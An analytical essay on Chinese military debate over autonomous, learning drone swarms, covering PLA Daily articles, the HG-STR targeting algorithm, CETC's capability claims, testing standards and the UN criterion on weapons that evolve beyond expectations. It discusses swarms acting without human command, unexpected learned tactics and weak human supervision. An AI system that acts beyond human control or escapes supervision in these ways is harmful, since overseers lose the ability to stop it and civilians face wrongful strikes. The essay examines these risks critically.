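On October 29, 2026, Wang Jun and Yan Zhensheng argued in PLA Daily for large numbers of cheap drones that organize themselves, adapt, and work out their own moves against an opponent. Their term for working out moves this way, *zi boyi*, is also the usual Chinese translation of "self-play", but here it means a combat ability, not a training method. They want a swarm to rely less on orders from the rear and to judge the situation, divide up targets, and attack by itself.

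Their main reason is that such a swarm is hard to stop. If the enemy destroys some drones or cuts a link, the others fill the gaps and keep attacking. They would also send expendable drones deep into defended airspace, since no crew is at risk. The tactics they recommend include decoys, changes of formation and simultaneous attacks on several targets, which presumably work better when the enemy can't anticipate them.

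Wang and Yan use "controllable" to describe the whole sequence of locating a target, firing at it and assessing the damage. They expect to achieve this control through autonomous work at the front and fast computation. Here "controllable" seems to mean that the sequence keeps running smoothly, whereas a commander who asks whether a swarm is controllable usually wants to know whether a person can stop it.

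In an older argument about speed, a contributor to PLA Daily (2021) wrote that decisions based only on a commander's experience have become too slow. The writer put the time needed to observe, orient, decide and act at about three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, drones found and struck targets almost at once. These figures may not measure the same thing in each war, but the trend supports the writer's view. The writer also expected the course of a battle to become harder to foresee.

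That supports letting machines make more decisions during a fight, but it is a much weaker reason to launch them without knowing how they behave, because testers study their behavior in the months before a battle.

Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, told The Wall Street Journal that there is a growing consensus in Chinese military publications that autonomous systems could outperform people at specific tactical tasks. An unnamed Chinese defense expert quoted in World Journal's *中無人機精進「團滅」敵方 6.6毫秒決策、殺傷率100%* went further. Commenting on a new algorithm from Northwestern Polytechnical University, the expert predicted that drones completely cut off from human command could act on one final order, to search for and destroy all enemies.

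The algorithm, HG-STR, is a neural network that takes about 6.6 milliseconds per decision. Each drone stores the last observed positions of its partners and enemies. It first chooses whether to search or attack, then picks a target, then sets how much ammunition to use. In simulation, HG-STR completed 96 percent of its missions and destroyed every target. It still completed 94 percent when the researchers severely restricted the drones' communication range.

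A commander would want to know more before giving that final order. HG-STR represents the battle as a graph whose points, as World Journal describes them, are friendly drones, search areas and enemy targets. A fishing boat fits none of these categories. Unless some other software recognizes it first, the network can treat it only as part of the background or as an enemy. The test results also don't show when an order to destroy "all enemies" would end in real use. The simulator holds a fixed number of enemies, so the order ends when all of them are destroyed, but a drone over a real coast cannot determine whether it has destroyed the last one. The researchers plan further work on lost links, delayed messages and corrupted data.

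### Warnings in the same newspaper

In a list of dangers from military AI on the forum page of PLA Daily (2020), a contributor wrote that it was hard to guarantee that such systems would be robust and predictable, and compared the competition between major powers to a prisoner's dilemma. Each side may prefer that nobody field unreliable systems, but both field them because neither will risk falling behind.

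The same writer said accidents become more likely when armed forces deploy many of these systems on one battlefield, because each makes the others' surroundings more complicated. An enemy will also try to feed them bad data. The writer warned that as AI spreads from tactics to strategy, human supervision could weaken greatly or even disappear, and shorter decision times could tempt each side to strike first.

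Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University had reached a more hopeful conclusion a year earlier. *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control* (Wang and Dotson, 2019) describes his proposal to build a contest of algorithms into future operations and connects it with war control, the PLA's idea of managing how a conflict escalates. Li and the 2020 writer both expected algorithms to fight algorithms, but they disagreed over whether this would give leaders more control over a war or leave them too little time to exercise it. Neither had evidence from a real war between such systems.

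Other Chinese writers tried to define a role for people. Zhang Fengpo wrote in the title of a 2017 article, cited by Hsieh Yu-lin (2020) in Taiwan's air force journal, that military AI should emphasize the human role. Masafumi Iida (2020) of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies found that PLA writers expected human commanders and AI to make decisions jointly, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Machines would do most of the fighting at the front, while people moved to the rear to set strategy and direct campaigns.

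A later article on crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together (PLA Daily, 2023) was more specific. It proposed that people in the crewed vehicle assign the task and that the uncrewed vehicles carry it out fairly autonomously within a starting state, a final state and limits on what happens in between, which is a form of bounding. For example, a drone might have to leave from one point, arrive over another and stay below 500 meters on the way. The article also described uncrewed vehicles at the time as not very intelligent and having little autonomy, so the proposal was for equipment that the PLA mostly did not yet have.

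The most recent warning concerns uncertainty that officers may not notice. On November 5, 2026, a PLA Daily commentator argued that although AI had made the battlefield far more transparent, uncertainty remained in command, embedded less visibly in every link of the chain. In a hypothetical case, a screen might label a ship "enemy, 97 percent" even though the recognition software has never handled that kind of ship in that kind of light. An officer reading the screen might not notice the problem, whereas one looking through binoculars in haze would at least know that the view was poor.

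Sam Bresnick's 2024 study for CSET documented Chinese experts' doubts about military AI. UDN's *軍事AI實戰／共軍無人戰力 有產業規模優勢* reports his more recent view that, as Ukraine has shown, developing autonomous drones is not the same as using them effectively in a hard-fought battle. Training operators quickly, planning attacks and keeping drones from hitting the wrong target matter as much as the drones' performance. Military AI must also be trained on secret data, such as the electromagnetic signatures of radars and weapons, and the PLA has little combat experience from which to collect it.

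Jie Zhong, an analyst at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, told UDN that PLA drones could carry out only single tasks for the unit that owned them and could not yet conduct swarm operations on any real scale. If he is right, the debate over what commanders must know about learned swarms began before they had any to use. But he was judging from outside, and the Chinese companies that build swarms give a very different account.

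### CETC's five capabilities

In September 2026, CETC's research institute proposed judging swarms by five core capabilities and assessed China's progress in each, according to Liang's report in the Global Times, a state newspaper.

| Capability | What CETC claims for Chinese swarms | What CETC considers unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Swarms of identical drones recover from losses, broken links and interference | Mixed swarms in heavily contested conditions |
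| Situational awareness | Drones combine their sensor data to identify and locate targets | Small targets against a cluttered background |
| Planning and decision-making | Large fixed-wing swarms change formation, plan paths and divide tasks | New tactics and adapting to an opponent |
| Mission execution | Swarms handle everything from reconnaissance to damage assessment | Working with ground and sea vehicles and with other services |
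| Autonomous learning and evolution | Swarms improve through reinforcement learning and repeated contests | Fully autonomous learning in operation |

CETC's list of key features of a swarm includes robustness and "collective emergence", but not predictability or human control. A robust swarm can keep working in ways that nobody expected.

A swarm could even score worse on these capabilities because of the limits placed on it. Suppose two swarms lose contact with headquarters for five minutes. The first carries on and destroys its target. The second turns back after two minutes because its rules require it to return if it goes that long without permission to continue. The second would score lower on a test of mission execution, although some commanders would trust only that swarm.

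CETC makes swarms and was writing about what separates a useful swarm from an impressive display, so it had little reason to discuss who may authorize a launch. The PLA could set requirements for control in its contracts or classified rules. The list is therefore better evidence of what a major supplier tries to improve than of what the PLA will accept.

Two of the admissions in the last column matter a good deal to a commander. A system that has trouble with small targets in clutter will have trouble telling a fishing boat from a patrol boat near a busy shore. And if adapting to an opponent is still at the exploratory stage, the tactics that MARL researchers report from their simulators are probably some way from being used in CETC's products.

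### Test standards

Military testers would need agreed measures to evaluate a learned swarm, and Chinese researchers have complained that they lack them. In *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) write that uncrewed swarms typically show emergent behavior because their members form their own network and interact in complex ways. They found that testers faced unclear indicators, vague standards and outdated methods. The journal received their manuscript in March 2022, so the complaint describes the field at that time.

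Zhao and colleagues proposed choosing indicators based on the key technologies a swarm depends on, and sorted existing indicators into basic and composite types. A basic indicator measures one thing, such as the time a swarm needs to regroup after a loss. A composite indicator combines several measurements into a score. The score is convenient for comparing swarms, but it is risky to rely on when deciding whether to approve one.

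Suppose testers give mission success and survivability a weight of 0.4 each and staying inside the assigned area a weight of 0.2. A swarm that scores 95, 95 and 30 on these measures gets 82 overall. It ranks above a swarm that scores 80 on all three, even though it often leaves its area. The first swarm would fail if the testers instead required at least 70 on every measure.

Emergence can also be measured, though crudely. If ten drones destroy six targets when acting separately and nine when acting together, cooperation has raised the result by half. An engineer can use that figure to decide whether coordination is worthwhile, but a commander can't learn from it how the drones destroyed the extra three targets or what the group does when cooperation breaks down.

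By September 2026, CETC was still calling for stronger testing through frequent demonstrations and realistic drills. It also asked for unified standards, but their purpose was to make different companies' systems compatible. No Chinese military standard for testing a learned combat policy appears to be public. A classified one may exist, and a PLA test center could also test strictly without a written standard.

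The United States has published at least a general requirement in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The 2023 version called for tests showing that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries that use practical countermeasures. Passing would be much harder than beating a scripted red team, but testers can decide how hard the adversary should try. A red policy may find a reliable way to beat the frozen swarm after training against it for a month, even though it may find nothing in an afternoon.

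### A weapon that evolves beyond expectations

In a 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, China's government listed evolving by itself beyond human expectations as one characteristic of an unacceptable weapon. This criterion bears directly on learning, but it is hard to tell whether it covers a policy that learned its tactics in a simulator and stopped learning before being loaded onto a drone.

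On a narrow reading it does not, because the weapon is only what flies, and its network's weights don't change in flight. The weapon may do something surprising, but it already had the ability to do so at launch, and testers had the chance to find it. The UN experts' drafts support this reading by singling out learning during use.

On a broader reading, the evolution took place in training, when the policy learned by itself through millions of interactions with a simulated environment. Some Chinese researchers have claimed that the results surpassed expert knowledge. If a pair of drones unexpectedly learned to use one of its members as bait, freezing the network afterward only preserves that behavior. Someone concerned with a weapon's effects has little reason to care whether it learned a dangerous behavior in simulation or after deployment.

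The broad reading captures a real worry, but taken literally it covers too much. It would include any self-play program that surprised its designers, even one that had only found a better way to avoid a collision. Whether a program meets the criterion also depends on when people form their expectations. Designers who have watched the bait tactic in 500 test fights now expect it, even if it astonished them the first time. If the criterion refers to what people expect at launch, whether a frozen policy meets it could depend on how thoroughly the designers had tested it.

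The narrow reading fits the wording better, since the weapon itself has to do the evolving. Most of the policies that Chinese groups have published would then fall outside the criterion. Engineers could also get around the rule easily by keeping a policy fixed during the day's flights, retraining it overnight on the recordings and launching the new version the next morning. No drone would learn in flight, but after a month the swarm could behave quite differently from the one that the testers approved.

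Even with fixed weights, a network that has a memory, like HG-STR's, acts differently as the memory fills. Storing an enemy's last position hardly counts as evolution, but a larger memory might let the network detect and exploit an opponent's habits during a fight, which looks much more like learning.

CETC's fifth capability is hard to reconcile with the working paper on either reading. The company treats fully autonomous learning in operation as its next goal, while Chinese diplomats list self-directed evolution among the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. The two positions are compatible only if the learning stays within what people expect, and someone would have to show that it does. The 2026 UN talks do little to resolve this, because the final text that China welcomed no longer includes an explicit call for predictable weapons.

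### How much may an officer decide?

A requirement to know a swarm well before using it has little effect if frontline commanders have no say in its use. PLA Daily has run at least four articles since July 30, 2026, on giving these commanders more freedom to act without orders, according to DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026), which draws on the South China Morning Post.

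The July article called mission command the basic mode of distributed operations. Under mission command, a superior sets the objective and leaves the method to the subordinate. Dispersed units that receive no orders in real time would decide for themselves how to carry out the superior's intent.

In the October 18 article, Shi Jiading and Zhao Lin complained that troops in recent conflicts had missed opportunities because they had to ask permission level by level. If three levels of command take two minutes each, a truck driving at 50 kilometers per hour will have moved five kilometers before the unit gets permission. Shi and Zhao proposed that a unit's authority widen automatically under sudden threat and narrow again afterward. They also pointed out that large, fixed headquarters are easy to find and hit. A unit that already holds authority can keep fighting after its headquarters is destroyed.

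But Shi and Zhao would keep strategic and campaign-level operations under central command. According to the PLA Daily summary of the article, all its other proposals depend on centralized, unified command.

On November 2, Xu Changshuai and Feng Xiaoyu of the Air Force Research Institute described how Ukrainian units using the Delta battlefield system can strike targets inside their assigned area without asking again if they received the authority beforehand. "Time has become a scarcer tactical resource than firepower," they wrote. Their article appeared on the newspaper's page about foreign armed forces, where praising a method does not commit the PLA to using it.

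These writers are discussing people, and their ideas don't fully apply to a learned swarm. Software can check both conditions that Xu and Feng describe, but a human unit can also hold its fire when a target meets both and still looks wrong, for example because children are standing around the supposed launcher. Mission command depends on subordinates who understand what their superior is trying to achieve, but a learned policy has only its observations, its assigned task and whatever its reward encouraged.

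Authority that widens automatically would be even riskier in software. If a swarm gained permission to fire whenever it detected a missile launch, an enemy could trigger that permission by convincingly faking a launch.

A military can also give its machines more autonomy while giving its officers less. According to DroneXL, PLA commanders must share responsibility with a political commissar, and the unit's party committee oversees the most important decisions. Under such a system, senior leaders might keep the decision to launch and then let the swarm fight with almost no supervision. The Wall Street Journal observed that swarms suit centralized control particularly well, whereas Western forces encourage decisions in the field. A party that worries about its junior officers' judgment may think it safer to rely on a program that does the same thing in every unit.

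The party doesn't seem to trust the program either. Toyo Keizai's headline refers to a distrust of AI that the party can't shake off. In a 2025 PLA report that Gertz describes in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng predict that unmanned warfare will become a primary mode of combat, and they want to preserve party control over operations as it does. In the second part of Gertz's column, the American analyst Arostegui suggests that US and allied forces willing to delegate more could be decisively faster than PLA formations "bottlenecked by mandatory political oversight and ethical reviews".

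Arostegui treats the reviews as a handicap, but they might also lead someone to ask for the test results. Whether they do depends on what the reviewers receive. A party committee told only that a swarm won 87 percent of its simulated fights has no better basis for a decision than a lone commander with the same figure.

The number of drones per person limits how closely anyone can supervise them after launch. State television has claimed that one technician can direct up to 96 Atlas drones, which launch at three-second intervals and identify and lock on to targets by themselves (任, 2026, *陸官媒一次曝光解放軍「無人軍團」 1人可控96架無人蜂群*). A technician who divided each minute equally among 96 drones would have about 0.6 seconds for each. The technician can choose a task for the group, watch for obvious trouble and perhaps call the drones back, but would have to leave the choice of almost every individual target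 to the software, however much discretion the PLA eventually gives its officers.
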